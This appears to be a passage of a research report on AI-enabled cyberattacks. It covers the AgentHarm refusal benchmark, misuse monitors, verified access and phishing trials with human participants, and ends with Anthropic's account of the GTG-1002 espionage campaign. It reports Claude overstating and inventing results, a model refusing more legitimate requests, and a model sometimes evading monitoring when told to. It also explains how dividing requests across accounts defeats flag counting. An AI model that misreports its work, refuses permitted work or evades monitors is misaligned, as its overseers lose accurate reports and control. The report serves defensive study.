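A long horizon on narrow tasks doesn't guarantee success on a chain either. An expert might spend ten hours finding a single flaw, whereas a ten-hour intrusion might consist of 20 smaller problems on different machines. The doubling time is evidence that the underlying skills are improving quickly, but we can't use it to predict when an agent will manage a particular intrusion.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

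A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own systems, while other developers, many of them in China, publish theirs. Anyone can download these open-weight models, change them and run them privately.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

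The lag was larger on a whole attack than on separate skills. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched models from February on narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 only up to step 11, then stalled, getting no further than Opus 4.5 from the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, but the results are consistent with the idea that long chains of steps magnify small differences in reliability.

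Open-weight models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs help only if they fail for different reasons.

A company that runs its own model can monitor conversations, block dangerous requests, close accounts and withdraw the model if it proves too risky. It loses these options once it publishes the weights. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often undo that training easily. Safeguards did little to hinder AISI's tests of the two open-weight models.

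Defenders therefore have the length of the lag to prepare before a similar ability becomes available without a provider's controls. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, would appear between March and June 2027. That is an extrapolation from two models, and AISI warned that its estimate does not show whether open-weight developers will reproduce the jump that began with Mythos Preview. In July, AISI and its US counterpart jointly found that Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, trailed the best American closed models on cyber tasks.

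## Tests of refusal and of detection across many steps

AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy tests. An ordinary customer who requests the same attack would face a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and the developer's monitoring software, which may block the exchange or flag the account. Both safeguards are easiest to apply to a chatbot that answers one question at a time. They are harder to apply to an agent because it works through many subtasks, and a subtask can look legitimate when its purpose is not visible.

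### Scoring refusal and competence together

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents refuse 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each task requires two to eight tools, usually in a set order because one tool supplies information the next one needs. Each task has four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint about where to start, for a total of 440. The tools are harmless imitations, such as an email function that sends nothing.

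A refusal rate can't distinguish an agent that agrees to a task and fails from one that agrees and completes it. The main measure is therefore a harm score, based on a checklist that people wrote for each task. Most items are fixed conditions, such as whether the agent used the right tools in the right order, and partly completed work earns partial credit. A language model judges only narrow points within the checklist, such as whether a message keeps to its topic. It also judges whether the agent refused, which is scored separately. The researchers also wrote a harmless version of every task to see how well each model did similar work when it had no reason to refuse.

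The table shows seven of the 15 models they tested, without any attempt to get round the models' training.

| Model | Refusals | Harm score | Harm score when the model did not refuse | Score on harmless versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8% | 62.2% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0% | 62.5% | 77.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 91.0% | 82.0% |
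| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 15.7% | 69.5% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 91.2% | 4.3% | 33.2% | 38.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 83.0% | 77.7% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini have almost the same harm score for different reasons. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed to nearly every task but often invented details or used tools in the wrong order, while GPT-4o mini refused about a fifth of them and did the rest better. Making a model more capable without making it refuse more often raises its harm score.

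The figures for models that usually refused are less certain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 91.0% comes from about 39 runs. On a separate, private set of tasks, the same score was 37.4%, and its refusal rate was 73.5% instead of 85.2%. GPT-4o refused about half the tasks in each set. A refusal rate therefore depends a good deal on which tasks the testers choose, even when all of them are openly malicious.

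### The same request to an agent and to a chatbot

Andriushchenko and colleagues also wrote versions of the tasks that a chatbot could answer without tools. All four models they compared refused more often as chatbots than as agents.

| Model | Refusals as a chatbot | Refusals as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.6% | 81.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.2% | 86.4% |
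| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.5% | 88.6% |

They suggested that developers had concentrated their refusal training on chat. This is plausible, but the evidence from the Claude models is weak. The paper describes this comparison as covering 76 tasks, yet the percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 44. If 44 is right, each Claude model refused only three more requests as a chatbot than as an agent. Some of that difference may come from wording, because the chat requests were similar to the agent requests but not identical. On the same count, GPT-4o's gap was ten requests, which is stronger evidence.

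The loop itself doesn't seem to make models less careful. The researchers told models to describe, before acting, which tools they would use and how those tools fitted their plan, as in a ReAct loop. With this instruction, GPT-4o's refusals rose from 48.9% to 61.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 85.2% to 93.2%. A general instruction to think step by step made little difference. Perhaps a model is more likely to notice that a job is harmful when it has to write down what each action is for.

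A plain instruction to refuse malicious or illegal work had a larger effect on GPT-4o, which then refused 82.6% of the tasks. Mistral Large 2 still refused only 32.7%. A company can put such an instruction into its own product, but an attacker who writes his own scaffold would leave it out.

AgentHarm tests whether a model refuses when the harmful aim is stated openly and one agent is given the whole task. In a pipeline with a planner, each executor may receive only a fragment of the task, so a model could do well on AgentHarm and still carry out the fragments. The benchmark also has no follow-up messages from the user, and its tasks are much easier than a real intrusion.

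### Refusals in 2026

The system cards that developers publish with new models now include tests of malicious agentic requests. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model refuses malicious cyber requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses more legitimate ones. Claude Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on Anthropic's safety tests for coding and computer use, so refusals did not improve steadily from one model to the next.

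Mythos 5.1 followed in September 2026. Anthropic found that it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations. Performance on single requests and in longer conversations can evidently change independently, so developers have to measure both.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra recognised potential harm better than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often avoided harmful actions in OpenAI's agentic tests, which assess the model's actions as well as its final reply. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of adversarial cyber prompts, while Sol refused 59.0%. OpenAI had generated these prompts to defeat earlier models, so Sol's low score is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary requests. Half of the prompts came from an attack system that OpenAI had not used in training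 Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's style.

These results show that agents refuse more harmful work than they used to. But because the results compare one model with another, they don't show whether the gap between agents and chatbots that Andriushchenko and colleagues found in 2024 has closed.

Refusal training can also weaken from one version to the next. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested OpenAI's next flagship before its release in November. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant without OpenAI's outer safeguards rarely refused the requests in one biology test, although the corresponding variants of earlier models had refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request. Variants with the full safeguards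 had refused throughout. Outer safeguards can therefore compensate for a weakness in the model, but they may also hide it from anyone who tests only the finished product.

### What a monitor can see

A monitor is software that reads what goes into and comes out of a model and looks for misuse. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formal definition of the simplest case, which it calls direct harm:

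∃ i ≤ t, ∃ h ∈ H : cᵢ ⊨ h.

Here H is the set of harmful aims, and cᵢ is one item in a record that has reached length t. The condition holds if at least one item reveals a harmful aim by itself. A monitor can catch such a case without any context.

In a decomposition attack (the benchmark's term), the requests add up to a harmful aim that none of them reveals alone. A person or another agent may split up the task, and the parts may go to several tools and agents over a long time. Any planner that delegates also divides work, so division is not suspicious in itself and a monitor has to work out what the parts are for. It cannot rely on a list of harmful aims, because nobody can write down every one in advance.

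*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that an agent typically does some damage, such as obtaining login details, several requests before it completes its aim. A monitor that raises an alarm only when the aim is certain may therefore identify the attack correctly but too late to prevent much of the damage.

A provider can judge a single request, a session, an account or a group of linked accounts. Each wider view shows more but requires the provider to store and connect more information.

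| What the monitor judges | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One request | An openly harmful request | An aim that only several requests reveal |
| One session | Steps that build towards an aim | Work that continues in another session |
| One account | Repeated attempts over days or weeks | Work divided among accounts |
| Linked accounts | One operation that uses several accounts | Work outside the provider's service |

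Suppose a monitor flags 0.1% of an ordinary customer's requests and 1% of an attacker's. It is poor at classifying single requests. It misses 99% of the attacker's, and a customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one false flag.

The provider could instead review an account only after five flags in 1,000 requests. If the flags are independent, an attacker reaches that number 97% of the time and an ordinary customer 0.4% of the time. This improvement comes entirely from counting flags, since the monitor's accuracy on each request is unchanged. But if the attacker splits the 1,000 requests equally among ten accounts, the chance that any of them reaches five flags is only about 3%. The provider recovers the improvement only if it can link the accounts.

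### How providers monitor sequences and accounts

OpenAI assesses cyber risk at the level of an operation or campaign. Its threat model explicitly includes a user who combines individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

Its monitoring starts with a quick classifier that checks whether a message concerns biology or cybersecurity. If so, a slower reasoning model decides which category of risk the response belongs to and blocks it if the risk is high. This saves money because the expensive check runs on only part of the traffic, but cases that the classifier misses never reach the reasoning model. If each stage independently caught 95% of harmful cases, the two together would catch about 90%.

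For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity while the model writes. If that activity suggests harmful content, the system pauses the output until a separate check determines whether to block it.

OpenAI tested its reasoning monitor on difficult cases from real traffic, its own investigations and synthetic examples, and found that it performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. The models had become far better at hacking by then, so a monitor that misses the same share of cases now lets through help that is more dangerous.

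OpenAI also acts on whole accounts. Repeated attempts to chain exploits or to search for software flaws on a large scale can lead to deeper automated review and sometimes to human review. The company may then monitor the account more closely, make the model refuse more, restrict its abilities or close the account. Companies that build services on OpenAI's models can send an identifier for each user, which lets OpenAI act against one user without cutting off the rest. Anthropic also closed accounts after noticing suspicious activity in the September 2025 espionage campaign.

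A separate OpenAI system monitors agents for malfunction rather than misuse. It checks the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and can pause a conversation. It runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI says running it takes significant computing power. When developers' requests are not linked to a conversation, the system checks each one individually, but cannot join them into a sequence or automatically pause the work.

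The reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. OpenAI tested how well models could control their written reasoning when instructed to. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate tests, Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI told it to. An agent's actions are harder to disguise, since an attack needs them to take effect, so a monitor that also examines them has better evidence.

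To judge a long sequence, the provider has to keep it, which conflicts with customers' privacy. From Mythos 5 and Fable 5 onwards, Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days to help manage malicious activity, according to *Behold Mythos!* from DeepLearning.AI. That would cover all the simulated attacks described so far, the slowest of which took days. It would not cover an attack spread over several months unless the provider kept a summary of earlier warnings.

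### False alarms and honest security testers

Attackers are rare among a large provider's customers, so even a low rate of false alarms affects many honest people. If the provider in the earlier example had 100,000 ordinary accounts and 100 attackers, the five-flag rule would catch 97 attackers and about 360 honest customers. Nearly four in five of the accounts under review would belong to honest customers. This is a good reason to respond in stages instead of closing every account that reaches five flags.

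The same trade-off appears in actual results from a SecureBio test reported by OpenAI, in which models with safeguards received both dangerous and harmless biology requests. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the dangerous requests, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Security work is harder to classify because testers hired by a company to check its network take many of the same steps as an intruder. They look for weaknesses, write code to prove a weakness is real and see how far into the network it leads. If the monitor flagged 1% of their requests, as it does an attacker's, the five-flag rule would pick out 97% of the testers too. A longer record gives the provider more evidence of what someone is doing, but not of whether the network's owner agreed to it.

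*Behold Mythos!* describes classifiers that flag cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5. The system can then refuse the request, or pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tell the user that it has done so. If the request is passed on, an honest tester who was flagged by mistake still gets some help.

### Verified access

The more direct response is to check who is asking. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

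Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for defenders. Before Astra's release, OpenAI planned to open the model's most advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers, then more widely through Daybreak Blue, a level of access for defensive work. OpenAI measured how much defensive work its models completed with and without Daybreak Blue.

| Work | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
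|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Daybreak Blue also raised completion of a third kind of work, finding, analysing and repairing flaws, to 100% for both models.

With standard access, Astra completed about one in 40 of the tasks that involved proving a flaw, although it was clearly able to do most of them. The standard safeguards therefore leave a defender without verified access with little help in proving flaws. The same figures suggest that an attacker with a standard account would also get little help, at least if he asked in a similar way.

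Daybreak Blue leaves some limits in place. Even with this access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the arbitrary cyber requests in another test. Monitoring continues, and individual members must turn on stronger account security.

It is easier to verify who a customer is than what they are doing. OpenAI's threat model includes both approved testers who attack networks they have no permission to test and intruders who take over approved accounts. A stolen approved account would be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one because the provider trusts it. Getting verified may also be harder for independent researchers and volunteers than for companies with a security department. OpenAI lets individuals apply, but is opening the programme in phases.

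### Models on the attacker's own hardware

None of this monitoring works if the attacker runs a downloaded model on his own computers, because the developer then sees no requests, actions or accounts. Only the model's trained refusals remain, and those are often easy to undo. SecureBio's early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, which lacked the outer safeguards and rarely refused, suggests how little protection may remain.

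Monitoring by the leading providers is therefore no obstacle to attackers who are willing to use models that trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, the lag AISI estimates. It still matters for attackers who want the strongest model, or who lack the money and skill to run a large one themselves. If an attacker rents computers to run a model, the company that owns them may notice unusual activity, though it may not be able to see the model's text.

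Detection then falls mainly to the defenders of the organisation under attack. They can observe failed logins, unusual connections and files leaving the network, but not the planning or any preparation that happens elsewhere, so they may be able to respond only in the later stages. Unlike a provider, they know, or can find out, whether anyone authorised a test of their network.

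## Trials of automated deception with human participants

An attacker who cannot get past a company's software may try to deceive one of its employees instead. In phishing, the attacker sends a message that tricks the recipient into opening a link or giving away a password. Spear phishing is tailored to one person and happens in stages. The attacker researches the person, sends a message and sometimes keeps up a conversation for days. Fraudsters use the same stages to take money directly.

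### Why these attacks need trials with people

A login page accepts or rejects a password the same way every time, so researchers can let an agent practise on a copy of it, but they can't copy a person. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) studies marketplace scams with language models on both sides of every conversation, which puts nobody at risk but shows only how one model responds to another.

People's opinions are somewhat better evidence. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated how suspicious AI-written emails and real phishing emails seemed. The researchers did not test the emails on their intended targets because of ethical concerns. Raters look for faults in an email, which few people do while clearing their inbox.

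To learn how people actually respond to deception, researchers have to deceive them, usually with an ethics board's approval and a full explanation afterwards. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) told volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails, but not that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers would record clicks.

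In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) made their trial part of a German university's compulsory training against phishing, without asking for individual consent. The university's administration and staff council approved the trial. The university required them to warn staff in advance. They also had to record clicks anonymously, so nobody could withdraw their data later.

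These conditions affect the results. A warning probably lowers the click rate. Researchers also may not steal from participants, so every trial replaces the real loss with a harmless substitute.

### Matching an expert's email

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and assigned them at random to four groups. Each person received one email with a harmless link.

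| Source of the email | Tailoring | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | Very little | 12% |
| Human experts | One email for the whole group | 54% |
| AI alone | A separate email for each person | 54% |
| AI, with a person checking and correcting | A separate email for each person | 56% |

For the two AI groups, an agent searched the web for information about each person and stopped when it had enough, usually after two to five sources. A language model then wrote the email. The agent's profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. Participants had given their university and field when they signed up, which made them easier to find.

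Most models refused when openly asked for phishing emails, but none refused to research a person. Heiding and colleagues suggested that safeguards work less well when a model acts as an agent, as Andriushchenko and colleagues had found.

The equal scores do not prove that the AI was as good as the experts. With about 25 people in each group, the true difference could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. A formatting error also made the link much longer than intended in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13, so the error may have raised the experts' score.

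To estimate the labour saved, the researchers did the same research and writing by hand for four people, which took about 34 minutes per person. Checking and correcting the AI's work took 2 minutes and 41 seconds, a saving of 92%. The paper's economic analysis gives 4 minutes and 24 seconds for this group, which would make the saving 87%. Without the human check, an email cost about four cents and took no human labour. The tool took about 260 hours to build, and at 34 minutes saved per email, it would take about 460 emails to save that much time.

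However, 34 minutes is the time needed to tailor an email by hand, and no participant received a hand-tailored email. Everyone in the expert group received the same email. The trial therefore shows how much work the AI saved, but not whether tailoring emails by hand would have produced a better result.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested phishing emails on 112 people. Between 30% and 44% clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69–79% for emails that people had written using an established method of persuasion. A year later, AI-written emails matched the click rate of those written by experts. The models tested in 2023 are now old, so the trial is mainly useful as a record of how quickly models improved.

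### Tailored emails on a larger scale

Czybik and colleagues made the comparison that the 2024 trial lacked. Of the university's 7,741 employees, 4,010 had public information linked to their email addresses. The researchers assigned most of these people to receive tailored AI emails, and smaller random groups to receive one of three alternatives. In a fixed workflow, language models extracted facts from web pages, wrote a profile, chose a sender and wrote the AI emails. A senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote the tailored human emails, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing.

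| Email sent to people with public information | Delivered | Clicked | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored, by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Tailored, by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, by AI | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, by a person | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |

These percentages are shares of delivered emails. The paper gives 10.0% for tailored AI emails, which is the share of emails sent.

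Among employees with public information, AI tailoring raised the click rate by about half compared with a generic AI email, but with 18 clicks in the generic group, chance could explain the difference. It roughly doubled the rate compared with the generic human email, which is harder to attribute to chance. The researchers conclude that AI tailoring almost triples the click rate, but their comparison includes generic emails to the 3,731 employees without public information, who clicked less often.

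The human expert did more than twice as well as the AI, but only one writer was tested. The researchers also used small models that ran on one graphics processor. ChatGPT produced better profiles when they tried it on a few consenting people, so the leading models of late 2026 might well narrow the gap.

The AI had a lower success rate than the expert but got far more clicks for the effort. Its 330 clicks cost roughly $100 in computing and searches. At seven minutes per email and a 24.2% click rate, the expert would have needed about 160 hours to get as many.

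More information about a person did not make the AI's emails more effective. The click rate was 12.7% for people with the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for those with the longest. Emails based on long profiles kept less of the detail, so the writing stage did not make good use of what the research stage had collected. People with a large public presence may also be more careful, although their click rates on generic emails were not significantly lower.

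### A week of conversation

In romance-baiting fraud, a scammer spends weeks or months winning a victim's trust before proposing a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent could build that trust.

The researchers told participants that they would chat with two people for at least 15 minutes each per day for a week. One of the two was an AI agent, which kept summaries of earlier days and could restart a conversation after a silence. The ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers banned links and calls, screened participants for distress and reviewed the chats twice a day. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

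At the end of the week, participants reported more trust in the AI than in the human partner, and a gap this large would rarely arise by chance alone (p = 0.007). On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four).

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who took part as one of their work duties, so these results don't show that an AI agent is better than a professional scammer. The AI and the human partners also recommended different apps for different reasons, which may explain some of the gap. Participants sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI, which suggests that its attentiveness mattered, but may also mean that it was easier to reach.

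Some participants briefly suspected the AI, but nearly all of them decided it was human. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mostly to hindsight.

Software was no better at detecting this kind of deception. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' content filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. The filters checked each message separately and identified none of the scams. They flagged some conversations, but only for harmless remarks.

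### Better text or an automated sequence

A single chatbot prompt can produce a persuasive email. To find out what automation adds, we have to separate the quality of the text from the work of connecting the stages of an attack.

Two trials mostly test the AI-written text. In one, reported in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) recruited 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Each received one to three AI-written emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked on at least one. The researchers didn't look up information about individual recipients, so a person could have obtained each email from a chatbot. Without ordinary spam or human-written emails for comparison, the trial can't show whether AI made the deception more effective.

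*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes a larger trial, with about 9,000 people at a university, in which AI emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation did as well as those written by communications professionals. Better text alone can therefore help an attacker considerably.

In the other email trials, the text and the sequence changed together. Czybik and colleagues' tailored and generic AI emails differed in the research behind them, their topics and the model that wrote them. Heiding and colleagues came closest to isolating one part of the automation by comparing the AI alone with the AI plus a human check. The results were similar, at 54% without the check and 56% with it, but the groups were too small to rule out a substantial effect.

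Automating the sequence reduces the labour needed for each email, so an attacker can reach more people. It doesn't make a recipient more likely to click if the text stays the same, and a person could produce that text by collecting the same facts and pasting them into a chatbot. The click rates in these trials therefore measure the research and writing, while the labour figures measure the effect of automation.

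In a conversation, an agent that remembers more, replies sooner or never gets tired could win more trust than a person, even if each message is no better written. To measure this, researchers would have to compare the agent with a person who asks a chatbot to draft each reply. In the trial by Gressel and colleagues, the human partners followed the same general plan as the agent, but the trial had no group of chatbot-assisted partners. None of the trials described here fully separates the effect of better text from the effect of automating the sequence.

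### From a click to a loss

People click on links for many reasons and may still stop before entering a password or sending money. One participant who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's trial, an 85-year-old retired doctor, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), a later journal version of the 2024 trial, reports that the literature has no credible estimate of how often a click earns a phisher money. It instead uses figures from legitimate marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry. If a successful fraud brings in $136, as the paper assumes, an AI email with a 54% click rate earns between $0.44 and $5.78 on average. At those rates, an attacker would have to email between 2,832 and 45,860 people to recover the cost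 of building the tool. The paper's estimate that AI can raise profits up to 50 times therefore depends heavily on a conversion rate that has not been measured for phishing.

Installing the app in Gressel and colleagues' trial is also a weak substitute for making an investment, because the app was free. Participants had agreed to talk to their partners every day, whereas most people can ignore a stranger's first message. The trial also left out the stage at which scammers take the money. In one scam operation that the researchers studied through interviews, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building, then handed the victim over to senior colleagues. Insiders considered this last stage too important to automate, but an agent that took over the earlier stages could still replace most of the labour.

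Trials that recruit volunteers may overestimate or underestimate real risk, because people who expect emails from a study may be more willing to open them or more suspicious of them. In the 2024 trial, only 60 of the 101 participants either clicked or promptly claimed their reward, so some of the others may never have read the email. Czybik and colleagues included the whole staff instead of relying on volunteers, but these employees had regular training and a recent warning.

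An attacker may need only one employee's mistake to get into a network. If employees click independently, a generic email with a 4% click rate has a 56% chance of getting at least one click from 20 employees, compared with 88% for a tailored email with a 10% click rate. With 100 employees, the generic email's chance rises to 98%, so tailoring adds little for an attacker who can email a whole organisation and accept any click. It adds much more for one who has to deceive a particular person.

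## A documented case: the espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' networks. Over the next ten days, the company closed the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. In November it published its findings in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic called the attackers GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. The estimate that AI can do 80–90% of the work of an intrusion comes from this case.

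The group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, so CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* wrongly gives 30 as the number of organisations breached. If a handful means three to six, the group got into 10–20% of its targets. The true number of intrusions could be higher, because Anthropic can see how customers use Claude but not what they do elsewhere.

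### People, an orchestrator and sub-agents

The operators built a scaffold that connected Claude Code to security tools. Its orchestrator gave subtasks to sub-agents, separate instances of Claude that carried them out. One might look for weaknesses in a network while another checked whether stolen passwords worked. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, so the operators misrepresented their purpose.

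Anthropic's report leaves unclear how much of the orchestration Claude did. In one passage, Claude itself divides the attack into subtasks, which would make the system an agent. In the next, the framework's own logic tracks the attack and moves it from phase to phase while Claude only carries out the steps, which is closer to a workflow.

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | What the AI did | What people decided |
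|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems in parallel and looked for possible weaknesses | The general direction |
| 3. Finding and testing weaknesses | Identified a weakness, wrote an exploit, tested it and reported the result | Whether to use the exploit |
| 4. Stolen logins and lateral movement | Collected logins, worked out what each one opened and mapped the internal network | Whether to use the logins, and whether to enter especially sensitive systems |
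| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | What to take out of the network and keep |
| 6. Documentation | Recorded the whole attack | What to do next |

After some intrusions, the operators apparently passed their access to other teams for longer-term spying.

The AI worked most independently in the fifth phase, when it judged which information was valuable. Supervision matters less here, even though no outside check shows whether a file is worth stealing, because a wrong judgement does the attacker little harm, whereas a clumsy break-in can alert the defenders.

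### What the 80–90% measures

Anthropic gives two examples of how people and the AI divided the work. In one, the AI spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness and getting into a network, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, the AI spent 2 to 6 hours on a database and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. At 10 minutes of review for every 4 hours of AI work, one person could in principle supervise 24 such operations at once.

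In these examples, people contributed roughly 3–5% of the total time. Anthropic estimates their share of the whole campaign's effort at 10–20%, so it must have counted something other than the time spent on these reviews, but it does not explain what.

Sources also differ on what the 80–90% estimate covers. In Anthropic's full report, it is the AI's share of "tactical" work, which excludes strategy. In the company's shorter web summary, it is the AI's share of the campaign. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified in December 2025. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he said that the group had automated 80–90% of the work that previously required people.

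The third version is the most useful for judging risk, but also the hardest to establish. Attackers have long used ordinary software to scan networks and try passwords. If Claude started a scanner that a person would otherwise have started, it saved that person a moment, not the hours the scan took. CyberScoop quotes Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, as saying that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools.

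Anthropic based its estimate on the pace of the activity, the number of requests and the pattern of use. At the peak of the campaign, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected this the next day.) Nobody could type that fast, so the requests were automated. However, a simple script or several instances of the model working in parallel could reach this rate, so the speed alone does not show how much judgement the model exercised.

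The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the system and took a lot of human labour. He thought the campaign would otherwise have required a team of about ten people. That matches the top of the five- to tenfold gain that 80–90% automation would give. The gain would be smaller for a group that had to build a new framework for every campaign.

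### The human approval points

Anthropic names three decisions that the operators made themselves: whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen logins for lateral movement, and which data to take and keep. Its web summary puts the total at perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. If "campaign" here means the attack on a single target, 30 targets would have required at most 120 to 180 decisions, and probably far fewer because most of the attacks failed.

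This is much looser supervision than Claude Code's default. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code asks the user before it edits a file or runs a command, unless the user switches to automatic approval. GTG-1002's operators instead made decisions between stages, and they did not approve every important step in advance. In Anthropic's database example, the AI created an account for getting back into the network before anyone reviewed its work.

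Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator". An approval point does not prove this. A spy agency might want to approve a break-in at a foreign ministry no matter how capable its software is, because a mistake could cause a diplomatic crisis. We cannot tell whether the AI needed the help without knowing how often the operators rejected or corrected its proposals, and Anthropic has not published those figures.

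Sources differ more in how they label the campaign than in the facts they report. Anthropic's web summary describes a large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention", while Klein called it "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) used "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous". This last label fits the evidence best, because people chose the targets and controlled the main transitions, and the AI did most of the visible work in between.

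The approval points are also weak evidence of how much human approval an attacker would need today. In 2026, OpenAI's Astra models got through AISI's Zero Energy network, which had no active defenders, without any human decisions.

### Results that were not real

Claude frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. It reported logins that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic concluded that the operators had to check everything carefully, and that this remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The verifiers in Lohrasbi and colleagues' experiments were similarly overconfident about success.

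Some false results are easy to detect. A target rejects an invalid login, and GTG-1002's framework also used the target's responses to test whether an exploit worked. But those responses don't show whether stolen information was already public, so someone has to look it up or know the subject.

Reviews that lasted only minutes seem too short for careful checking. In ten minutes, a person can read a summary and approve the next step, but can hardly verify four hours of work. Perhaps the operators did more checking outside Claude, where Anthropic could not see it, in which case people did more of the work than estimated. Or perhaps they accepted many claims without checking them and wasted effort on false leads.

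### Common tools and a custom framework

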